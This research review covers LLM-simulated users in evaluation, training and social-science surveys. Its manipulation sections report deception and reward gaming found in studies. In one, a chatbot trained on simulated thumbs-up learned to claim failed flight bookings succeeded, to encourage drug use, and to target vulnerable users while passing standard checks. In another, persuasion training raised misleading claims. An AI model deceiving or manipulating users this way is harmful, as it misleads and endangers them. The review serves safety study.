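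Part of the gap may arise because the simulated users talked to a newer assistant than the real ones had, and people behave differently with different assistants. Both sets of real users had talked to the assistants in WildChat, so the figures of 0.028 and 0.020 do not include this effect.

HumanLM ranked last in the τ-bench study but nearly tied for first on coding here, at 0.247. Behaving like a range of chatbot users is evidently a different skill from following the detailed instructions of a customer service task, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

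Mehri and colleagues also found that many simulators resembled each other much more than they resembled people. This weakens the common safeguard of repeating a test with several simulators and trusting the result if they agree. Mixing simulators helped when they behaved differently from each other. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for half the coding conversations and GPT-5.4 for the rest reduced the divergence slightly, to 0.226.

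In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion from 100,000 pairs of real and simulated conversations, also based on WildChat. Agreement between the two was low in English, Chinese and Russian. The models were better at simulating people who wrote like a language model, so a test with simulated users may mostly represent those people.

How simulators differ from real users depends on the setting. In the τ-bench study, simulators wrote too much. In WildChat, they wrote too little. According to *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real users there average 113 words per message, perhaps because they paste in code and documents, while prompted simulators average only 68 to 92. Simulators prompted without a length limit also kept going for six to nine turns, while real users stopped after about four. Telling simulators to "be brief" would make their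 messages more realistic in τ-bench but less realistic in WildChat.

### Profiles taken from real conversations

Instructions drawn from real users might avoid the caricature that invented ones can produce. *RealUserSim* (Zhu et al., 2026) extracted 7,275 profiles from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations. Each profile contains demographic details, instructions on how to behave and examples of the person's messages, and it goes into the simulator's prompt (*CUEing User Simulators*, 2026). On 600 conversations, the profiles raised the rate at which simulators matched real users from 24.2% to 45.3%, averaged over five kinds of behaviour.

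They also describe "directive amplification", a problem with handwritten instructions in which a model told to be impatient, for example, becomes absurdly impatient. The degree of exaggeration depends on the model. This would explain why GPT-5-mini became too uncertain when Zhou and colleagues told it to express some uncertainty.

On τ-bench, simulated customers with real profiles lowered agents' success by 3.2% to 3.5% on average. A drop is the right direction if ordinary simulated customers are too easy, but harder customers are not necessarily more accurate, and only a comparison with people on the same tasks could show whether the drop was the right size. The profiles also come from people talking to a chatbot, who may not behave the same way when an airline has lost their booking.

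### When prompting fails and retraining works

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, asked whether a simulator could close the gap with real users by improving itself, and whether that would make it better at evaluation. Their simulated users search for information in a conversation. A language model asked to play such a user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8.

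The researchers measured realism with a classifier trained to tell real messages from simulated ones. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. With an ordinary prompt for the simulator, the score was 0.88. The researchers also tried a handwritten instruction to be brief, examples of real messages, and an automatic loop that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and tested it on held-out data. None of these brought the score much below 0.85.

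Then they retrained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on real users' messages, and the score fell to 0.45. In each of four more rounds, they had the model generate several messages and trained it on those the classifier rated most human. The score stayed between 0.42 and 0.50, so nearly all of the drop came from simply imitating real users.

Three people also read whole conversations and tried to pick out the simulated user. They caught the prompted simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials and the retrained one in 4 to 11. Guessing would give about 15. A score as low as 4 is very unlikely by chance, so at least one reader could probably see a difference between the retrained simulator and the real user but mistook one for the other.

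Greater realism did not improve the ranking of search systems, because the ranking was already good. Kendall's τ between the prompted simulator's ranking and the ranking based on assessors' relevance judgements was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 on three years of data. It stayed high when the simulated user had no persona. The ranking's accuracy depended on the language model's ability to recognise a relevant passage, which doesn't require it to write like a person.

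Realism did affect how good the search systems appeared to be. The researchers ran each simulator's queries through a standard search method and scored the top five results from 0 to 1, then subtracted the score for real users' queries:

| Source of the query | Words per query | Overestimate, hard questions | Overestimate, easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 28 | 0.136 | 0.009 |
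| Prompted to be brief | 9 | 0.087 | −0.028 |
| Long query cut to length | 11 | 0.071 | −0.042 |
| Retrained simulator | 12 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

On the hard questions, real users' queries scored 0.016, and 86% of them found nothing relevant. The prompted simulator found something relevant on 57% of those failed searches, and the retrained one on 14%. A company that required a score of 0.05 before launch would have approved the system based on the prompted simulator but rejected it based on real users. Short queries alone did not remove the error; the retrained simulator also left out what real users leave out.

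This is the clearest evidence so far that retraining can fix a problem that prompting can't, although it covers a narrow task. A search user only has to write the next short message, while a τ-bench customer has to keep track of orders, preferences and fallback options. That may be why retraining worked here when the fine-tuned models did so badly in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The "real users" in this experiment were people writing messages for a research benchmark, not customers of a search engine. The retrained simulator also matched them much better as a group than individually: its search results on a given question correlated with the real user's at only 0.44.

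### Whether agents notice that the user is simulated

An agent might also behave differently because it can tell that the user is simulated, and it would often have enough information to tell. In a study by Mehri and colleagues, a simple classifier separated real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. Zerhoudi and colleagues asked two leading language models to pick out the human. The models were right 59% and 89% of the time against the prompted simulator, but no better than chance against the retrained one.

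Agents behave differently with simulated users than with people. In conversations collected by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o used polite wording in 52% of its messages to simulated customers and 41% of its messages to people. It was less likely to take unnecessary actions with simulated customers, but more likely to leave out or misstate information they had asked for. The chatbots in *PRISM-X* also gave more flattering replies to simulated users than to people.

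None of this shows that the agents recognised the simulation. Simulated customers were twice as polite as people, and a model may just respond politely to polite messages. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving an agent identical messages and changing only what it is told about who wrote them. More realistic messages should remove the difference if the wording causes it, but they may not be enough if recognition does, because an invented shop with 50 products could also reveal the test.

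## Assistants trained against simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, which tests the simulator more harshly than evaluation does. An evaluation runs a finished assistant, which triggers the simulator's errors only by accident. Training changes the assistant to raise its score, so if the simulated user responds too well to some kind of reply, the assistant produces more replies of that kind. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a reply that exploits such an error. An evaluation of 165 conversations, the size of τ-bench, would probably contain none. A training run of 100,000 conversations would contain about a hundred even if the assistant never changed, and training makes similar replies more likely each time. The same thing happens in reward over-optimisation, but here the faulty model simulates a person in a conversation.

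The assistant can also lead conversations away from the kind the simulator was trained on. A simulator fine-tuned on real messages has learned how people respond to existing chatbots. As training changes the assistant, its replies look less like those of existing chatbots, and the simulator's responses become less reliable.

### One assistant and four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by the assistants they produce. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same judges, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulated users started from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

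- The basic role-player received a summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted, with instructions to act like a person who is vague and sometimes makes mistakes.
- The second role-player opened with the real user's first message and improvised the rest.
- The third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator had trained on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also opened with a real first message.

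Each conversation had up to five exchanges. Two language models then scored it from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant had served the user's goal, which was shown to them but not to the assistant. The simulated user gave no scores, so it affected training only through its messages.

For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. At each turn, both assistants replied, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply, for at least five turns. Another test used WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. Each assistant wrote only the final reply in a conversation, and three other language models checked it against a list of about eleven requirements. The assistant whose reply met more of them won.

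| Simulated user in training | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | – |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Participants had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the basic role-player. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one, and chose it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. They often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long.

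### Where WildBench and people disagreed

Training with the basic role-player produced a small but statistically clear gain on WildBench, which the test with people did not confirm. The 95% interval from that test runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so there may still be a slight gain. Of the three assistants that people tried, the one that scored highest on WildBench also did best with people, but its lead was smaller with them.

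The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the overstatement. People were given only writing tasks, and the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player on WildBench was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points of checklist items, compared with 7.9 overall). A more likely reason is that meeting one more checklist item always counts as a win, while a person may not care about that item or may prefer a shorter reply. WildBench also comes from WildChat, so the assistant was trained with simulated users much like those in the test.

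The human study included only the weakest role-player. Unlike that role-player, the fine-tuned simulator uses real opening messages and was trained on real users' later messages, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the role-player's result from 55.4% to 59.9%, so some of the improvement that people noticed may come from the openings. Any developer with a log of first messages could add them to a role-player.

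### Personas, larger models and a second simulator

Adding personas to real openings made little difference. On WildBench, the assistant trained with both beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Using a newer 32-billion-parameter model as the role-player also made no clear difference. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but enlarging it to 32 billion helped. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the untrained assistant 75.0% of the time.

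Suh and colleagues suggest that stronger models role-playing users write more fluently but do not behave more like real users, whereas larger fine-tuned models predict real users' messages better. This fits the τ-bench results, where more capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

They also paired each trained assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations with different chatbots. The training judges' average scores, out of 100, were as follows:

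| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-player would see a 20-point gain from either kind of training and conclude that the choice of simulator didn't matter. Testing with a fine-tuned simulator instead reveals a gap of about ten points between the two. A second simulator can therefore provide a warning without new participants, but it has to behave differently from the first. The gap was only about five points when testing with the two other role-players.

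The test across simulators also failed to reveal that people saw no improvement in the assistant trained with the basic role-player. That assistant still scored 12 points above the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators. The judges that scored the test had also supplied the reward in training, so part of this gain may come from learning what they score highly. A large drop with a new simulator is a good reason to distrust the training, but a gain that persists still needs checking with people.

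Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulator. It wrote the next reply at various points in real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator and beat all three trained with role-players. WildBench favours this method because it also asks for a single reply. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored one to two points higher. Still, a team with enough real conversations to build a good simulator may get much of the benefit by training the assistant on them directly.

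### A thousand personas for one assistant

Role-playing simulators remain attractive when no real conversations exist. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to train a proactive assistant, which offers help without being asked and must judge when an interruption is welcome. They drew 1,000 profiles from a pool based on US census statistics. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each persona, then reacted as that persona to the assistant's suggestions. This produced about 100,000 training examples for a 3-billion-parameter model.

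Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 improved results the most, especially timing and the simulated users' ratings. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 brought no overall gain, and timing and ratings got slightly worse. Each persona contributed 100 activities, so the largest set also had ten times as many examples as the middle one. Xuan and colleagues think the additional personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. That seems likely when one language model writes all the personas, because those with different names and occupations may still have the same preferences about being interrupted.

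The scores also depended heavily on which model played the user. The assistant's decisions to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes 87.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 as the user, 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B. Either always speaking or always staying silent, whichever matched more often, would be right at least half the time, so the trained assistant did worse than a fixed rule with Llama. Yet Llama rated the interactions slightly higher than GPT-4.1 did, while Claude rated them much lower. Xuan and colleagues therefore don't treat any of these figures as estimates of quality for real users.

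In the first of two human checks, five raters judged whether the generated preferences suited the persona and the activity. They rated 67% usable, 25% borderline and 8% unusable. This shows that most examples were plausible, but a preference can be plausible even if few people hold it.

In the second, 34 participants each compared ten pairs of replies in short illustrated scenarios and preferred the personalised assistant's reply 62% of the time. Xuan and colleagues treat this result as descriptive. It is also weak evidence of personalisation, because the participants knew nothing about the simulated personas behind the replies and may have preferred replies that were better for most people.

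The same participants then tried an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated. The adaptive version received higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but with only about eleven people per group, the researchers again drew no firm conclusion. Neither study compared assistants trained on 100 and 1,000 personas, so the levelling-off has been found only with simulated users. On their own, the simulated results support the claim that a small model can learn patterns in one simulator's preferences and apply them to new activities, but they can't support claims about how much real users would benefit or what any one of them wants.

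### Manipulation learned from simulated approval

Safety researchers also use simulated users because they can't ethically train a chatbot to harm real ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The simulated user's feedback served as the reward. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and in most settings the same model also played the user. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

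In one setting, a simulated user asked for help booking a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting resembling therapy, users wanted approval for things like drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

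The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. These users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model, presumably because nothing in them would trigger the harmful behaviour.

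The attempted remedies were unreliable. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect than lying.

Even without human participants, these results show that ordinary training on rewards for harm can undo a model's safety training and lead it to single out a small group. They don't show that real people reward harm, because the researchers built that behavior into some of the simulated users. The set-up didn't guarantee either result, since the original model rarely gave harmful replies and training could reinforce them only when random variation produced them.

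Williams and colleagues argue that their findings matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback of this kind. That is reasonable, but the chatbot can target those users only if it can recognise them. In the simulation, prompts gave the vulnerable users a distinctive background and a tendency to reward encouragement. The researchers found that the profiles didn't need to call anyone gullible, but some cue still had to distinguish vulnerable users from the others. Real users' ratings are probably less consistent and less closely tied to anything they reveal about themselves. The simulation therefore can't show how quickly targeting would develop with real users or how many people it would affect.

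Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues regard that study as a conservative guide, because a model usually knows nothing about its annotators and can't tailor its deception to them. The human study supports the general mechanism, but convincing a paid annotator that faulty code works is very different from encouraging someone to take drugs.

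### Deception learned from simulated buyers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win customers, votes and social media likes. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or post. GPT-4o-mini then chose between the versions while playing 20 people with short biographies, one of whom was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model trained on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts and used GPT-4o to check the results for misleading content.

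Training increased the rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. A post counted as disinformation if it contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source article. The same training lowered Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%.

Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose 14%, but only from 2.28% to 2.60%. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the rates before and after training were identical.

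El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose for both models and both training methods, but the average change in election disinformation was zero, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Some of the differences between the two experiments are probably noise. The untrained Qwen model had received no feedback from either audience, so its disinformation rate should have been about the same in both, but it was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other.

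The human follow-up tested only whether the sales pitches were appealing. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with the second method. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers. Simulations rarely match the size of a human effect this closely. However, each person made about 24 choices, so the human figure is less precise than it would be if 925 people had each made one.

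A sales pitch can be checked for misleading claims against the product description, without human buyers. One pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the description never mentioned silicone. The experiment can therefore support the claim that training for a simulated audience's approval can increase misleading content, but it can't show that training on real people's choices would do the same. El and Zou leave that test to future work and note that real users might know enough to penalise false claims, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

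However, the finding applies directly to a company that trains its sales model on simulated buyers, because those buyers are the model's actual training environment. El and Zou also expect AI assistants to do some of the buying. If they do, the customer who reads the finished pitch may also be a language model.

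## Language-model personas in surveys and social experiments

*Moloch's Bargain* simulated buyers and voters by prompting a language model with short biographies. Social scientists use the same technique to simulate people who answer surveys or take part in experiments. They can often compare the simulated responses with existing human results. Most of these comparisons concern opinions rather than preferences between an AI system's outputs, but the same language models simulate both and probably make many of the same mistakes.

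### Silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) described a method they called silicon sampling. They wrote short first-person descriptions of people who had answered large American surveys, saying for example that the person was white, male, conservative and a strong Republican. The language model GPT-3 then continued each description with an answer to a survey question. A single simulated answer means little, but researchers can compare the distribution of thousands of them with people's answers.

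The descriptions also correct for the fact that internet users, who wrote most of the training text, are not a representative sample. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is

share saying yes = Σ P(yes | description) × P(description)

where the second probability comes from the real population. Suppose the model says yes 80% of the time as a young person and 40% as an old one. If 30% of the population is young, the estimate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%, or 52%, even if young people wrote most of the training text. This corrects only the mix of people. If the model is wrong about how old people answer, the estimate will be wrong too.

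In one test, GPT-3 and real respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Answering as one strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as "liberal, socialist, communist, atheist". Judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to a person, although four words give a judge little evidence. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for a human study. They did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

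### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments are closer to what preference learning needs, because many of them compare people's reactions to different texts. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 American participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers of people who had seen each version of the material, and the difference in simulated answers between versions was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

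The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. A correlation can't reveal this, because it would be 1 even if every prediction were three times the real effect. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

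Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 154 psychology and management experiments. It reproduced 76% of the 417 main effects that were significant with people, matching both direction and statistical significance. It reproduced only 47% of interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports the same 76% for main effects in media research, but only 27% for interactions.

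GPT-4 also produced a significant result for 71.6% of the effects that people did not show, which makes the 76% much less impressive. Suppose half of the effects a researcher tests are real. Even if GPT-4 detected every real one, a significant simulated result would raise the probability that an effect is real only from 50% to 58%, which is 1/(1 + 0.716). The evidence may be somewhat stronger than this, because the simulated samples were 50% larger than the originals and some of the human studies may have missed small but real effects.

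A later version of the study covered 156 experiments and several models. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but the simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. Simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5. Researchers can therefore learn something from the size of a simulated effect, but very little from whether it is significant.

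### Simulating a particular person

The best-known favourable result about individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and asked it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model gave the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. The participants took the survey again two weeks later and repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing one by the other gives the headline figure:

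68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

This does not mean that the simulation captured 85% of what makes people different. Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5, and the revision includes a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer to each question. It was right 59.3% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The same division would therefore give a score of 75% to a method that knows nothing about anyone. The interview simulation was right 69.4% of the time, so it covered half of the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency:

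(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

Among 200 participants, a simulation given only demographic facts was right 61% of the time, barely better than the baseline. One given the person's interview as well as their survey answers was right 73% of the time.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins from surveys instead of interviews. The dataset contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, which took each person about two and a half hours over four sessions. In an early test, the twins' accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the participants showed. The test also did not compare the twins with personas built from demographics alone.

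Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the simulated one, as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that answer higher than other twins.

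| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, the full twins would be off by 1.5 points on average, and a model with no information about the person would be off by 1.6. The 500 answers did help rank people, although the correlation of 0.197 is weak. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, a demographic persona might predict 3 for both, while twins might predict 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the twins' predictions show who scored higher.

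Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues reach such different conclusions partly because they asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey overlaps with what people talk about in a life-story interview. Park and colleagues report that participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies overlapped less with the stored answers.

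In the original study, Park and colleagues also calculated correlations differently, across many questions for each person. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than taxes, so a simulator that treats everyone the same can score well on that measure. Personalisation researchers usually need to know how users differ from one another, which the correlations in the table measure.

### Answers the model has read before

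A language model may reproduce a famous experiment because it has read about the result. Peng and colleagues found a clear example with the default effect, people's tendency to stick with the preselected option. Their digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a newly designed one.

Cui and colleagues argue that memorisation did not affect their results, because GPT-4 could not give specific details of several of the articles they asked about. This is a weak check, because a model could know, for instance, that people generally punish unfairness without remembering any particular paper about it. The high correlation for unpublished experiments in the *Nature* study is much better evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Such tests are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between language models and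 people, only one of which compared the models' predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

### Too little variety

Simulated people also resemble each other more than real people do. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' answers varied less than the human participants' on 154 of 164 measures. Hullman and colleagues list six other comparisons with the same result, including one by Bisbee and colleagues.

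*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies one cause. When asked to describe how answers should be distributed, a model correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B. When asked for one answer at a time, it chose A in all 200 attempts. Silicon sampling depends on these separate answers, treating each as a different respondent.

In preference learning, the same fault would distort the reward. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a reward gap of 0.85 between them (the natural logarithm of 70/30). If a simulator prefers the first reply every time, no finite gap fits the data, and the reward model will keep increasing its estimate until something else in training stops it. GPT-4's excessive consistency in AlpacaFarm may have had the same cause.

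Effects also look larger when personas' answers vary too little. Researchers often report an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the survey answers of personas given only demographic facts had a standard deviation 0.70 times that of people's answers. That alone would make an effect look 1.4 times too large. But those personas exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 8.2, so either their answers varied far less in the experiments than in the survey, or the experimental material also changed their answers too much.

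*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) attributes the lack of variety in simulated people to the practice of telling a chatbot to play a person. A base model, trained only to continue text, has learned the styles and views of a very large number of writers. Later training turns it into a consistent, helpful assistant and suppresses much of that range. Kang had base models write life stories, matched the stories to the demographics of real survey respondents, and then had the models answer as the people in the stories. The resulting distributions of opinion were closer to Pew Research Center survey results than those from existing persona methods. This may be a good way to restore variety, but it doesn't show that the model can predict a particular user.

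### Respondents who know and reason too much

Digital twins answered factual questions almost perfectly, even though the people they represented did not. They also failed to reproduce two well-known patterns in how people choose. In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose the better version. In the compromise effect, people favour an option more when it falls in the middle of the range. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes similar findings that language models only partly reproduce mental accounting, people's habit of treating money differently depending on its source or purpose, and are less affected than people are by how a choice is worded.

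Park and colleagues found that adding interviews and surveys did not help simulations predict a person's choices in economic games, in which people divide money or decide whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted simulations had average errors of 0.27 to 0.29. Always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people repeating the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. On average, the simulated players' choices were closer than people's to those that maximise earnings.

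People's answers in an interview may reveal their values but not what they do when money is at stake. Fine-tuning a model on the participants' data lowered the error to 0.24, but it did so by making the model predict nearly the same choice for everyone. It also made the predictions too generous instead of too self-interested.

### Groups as outsiders imagine them

A persona can make a simulated person fit a category too neatly. Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for human participants and 0.57 for personas based on demographics. Real conservatives and liberals hold a fair number of opinions typical of the other side, but the personas mostly hold the expected ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which models were less consistent when playing people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a conservative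 who welcomes immigration.

A persona's answers may not reflect the views of the group it is meant to represent. Wang and colleagues, in work that Hullman and colleagues summarise, asked language models to answer as members of various demographic groups. They compared the answers with what members said about themselves and with what outsiders thought members would say. The models' answers tended to be closer to the outsiders'. A plausible reason is that the models' training text often mentions a group without being written by its members.

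The errors also affect experiments. In the later version of Cui and colleagues' study, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. Cui and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models give the socially acceptable answer. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on questions where one answer was more socially desirable, and lower accuracy for participants with less education or income.

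These findings matter for tests of personalisation. Suppose a method adapts a chatbot to each user's demographic group, and a simulated user from that group judges the result. If the method and the simulated user rely on the same stereotype, the method will appear to work well even if actual members of the group would find the chatbot patronising.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the choices a researcher makes when simulating a survey: the model, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how to sample answers to the questionnaire. Even three options for each would give 81 ways to run the same study.

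Testing several versions of a simulator and reporting the one that agrees best with people makes the simulator look better than it is. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of matching a small human sample by luck. If the versions' results were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten matched. In practice they would not be fully independent, but the selected result would still overstate how well the simulator agrees with people.

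The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that did this with economic games. Manning and Horton defined the full set of games in advance, sampled from it at random, and used separate games for choosing prompts and measuring accuracy. Their estimate therefore applies to the whole set, even if the model had memorised some of the games, but not to games outside it.

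### The defence and the newest results

Defenders of simulation accept most of these faults but think researchers can correct them. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues point out that most studies used prompts containing just a few demographic facts and the question, and that even this crude method predicted the results of unpublished experiments. They concede that the predictions correlated poorly with field experiment results and with differences in effects between demographic groups. In a Stanford University article (2025), Anthis said that another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

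Part of that prediction has come true. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in their 2026 revision. Compared with demographic facts alone, interviews and surveys together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between simulated and real people. The simulations' standard deviation rose from 0.70 to 0.87 times that of real people, and the correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the participants' own responses closed a median of 69% of the gap. Neither approach measurably reduced the simulations' excess rationality in economic games.

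Even with interviews and surveys, the simulations exaggerated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from such a simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

Fine-tuning on other people's data also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On unseen studies, its predicted distributions of answers were 26% closer to people's than the base model's were, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

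Newer general-purpose models are not better in every respect. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o's demographic personas varied nearly as much as people do, unlike those of the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried several other models for their twins, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with modest results at best. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of drawing silicon samples from GPT-5.4 and finds that both produce samples that still differ meaningfully from human ones.

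The latest models predict population averages well, but so do much simpler methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specialised model with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The specialised model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% and 80.9% for the two Claude models, 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics, and 50% for guessing. On new questions, the Claude models' predictions were closer to the real distributions of answers. About 3% to 4% of their simulated answers would have to change to match people's, compared with 5% for the specialised model.

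### From opinions to preferences

The survey results closest to preference judgements concern shopping. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method developed by PyMC Labs with the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. A language model writes a free-text reaction to a product idea, and software converts the reaction into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the simulated ratings ranked products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability people achieve when asked twice. Asking for written reactions also preserved much of the variety that simulated answers usually lose. These results support using simulated people to rank outputs by average appeal, at least for familiar kinds of products.

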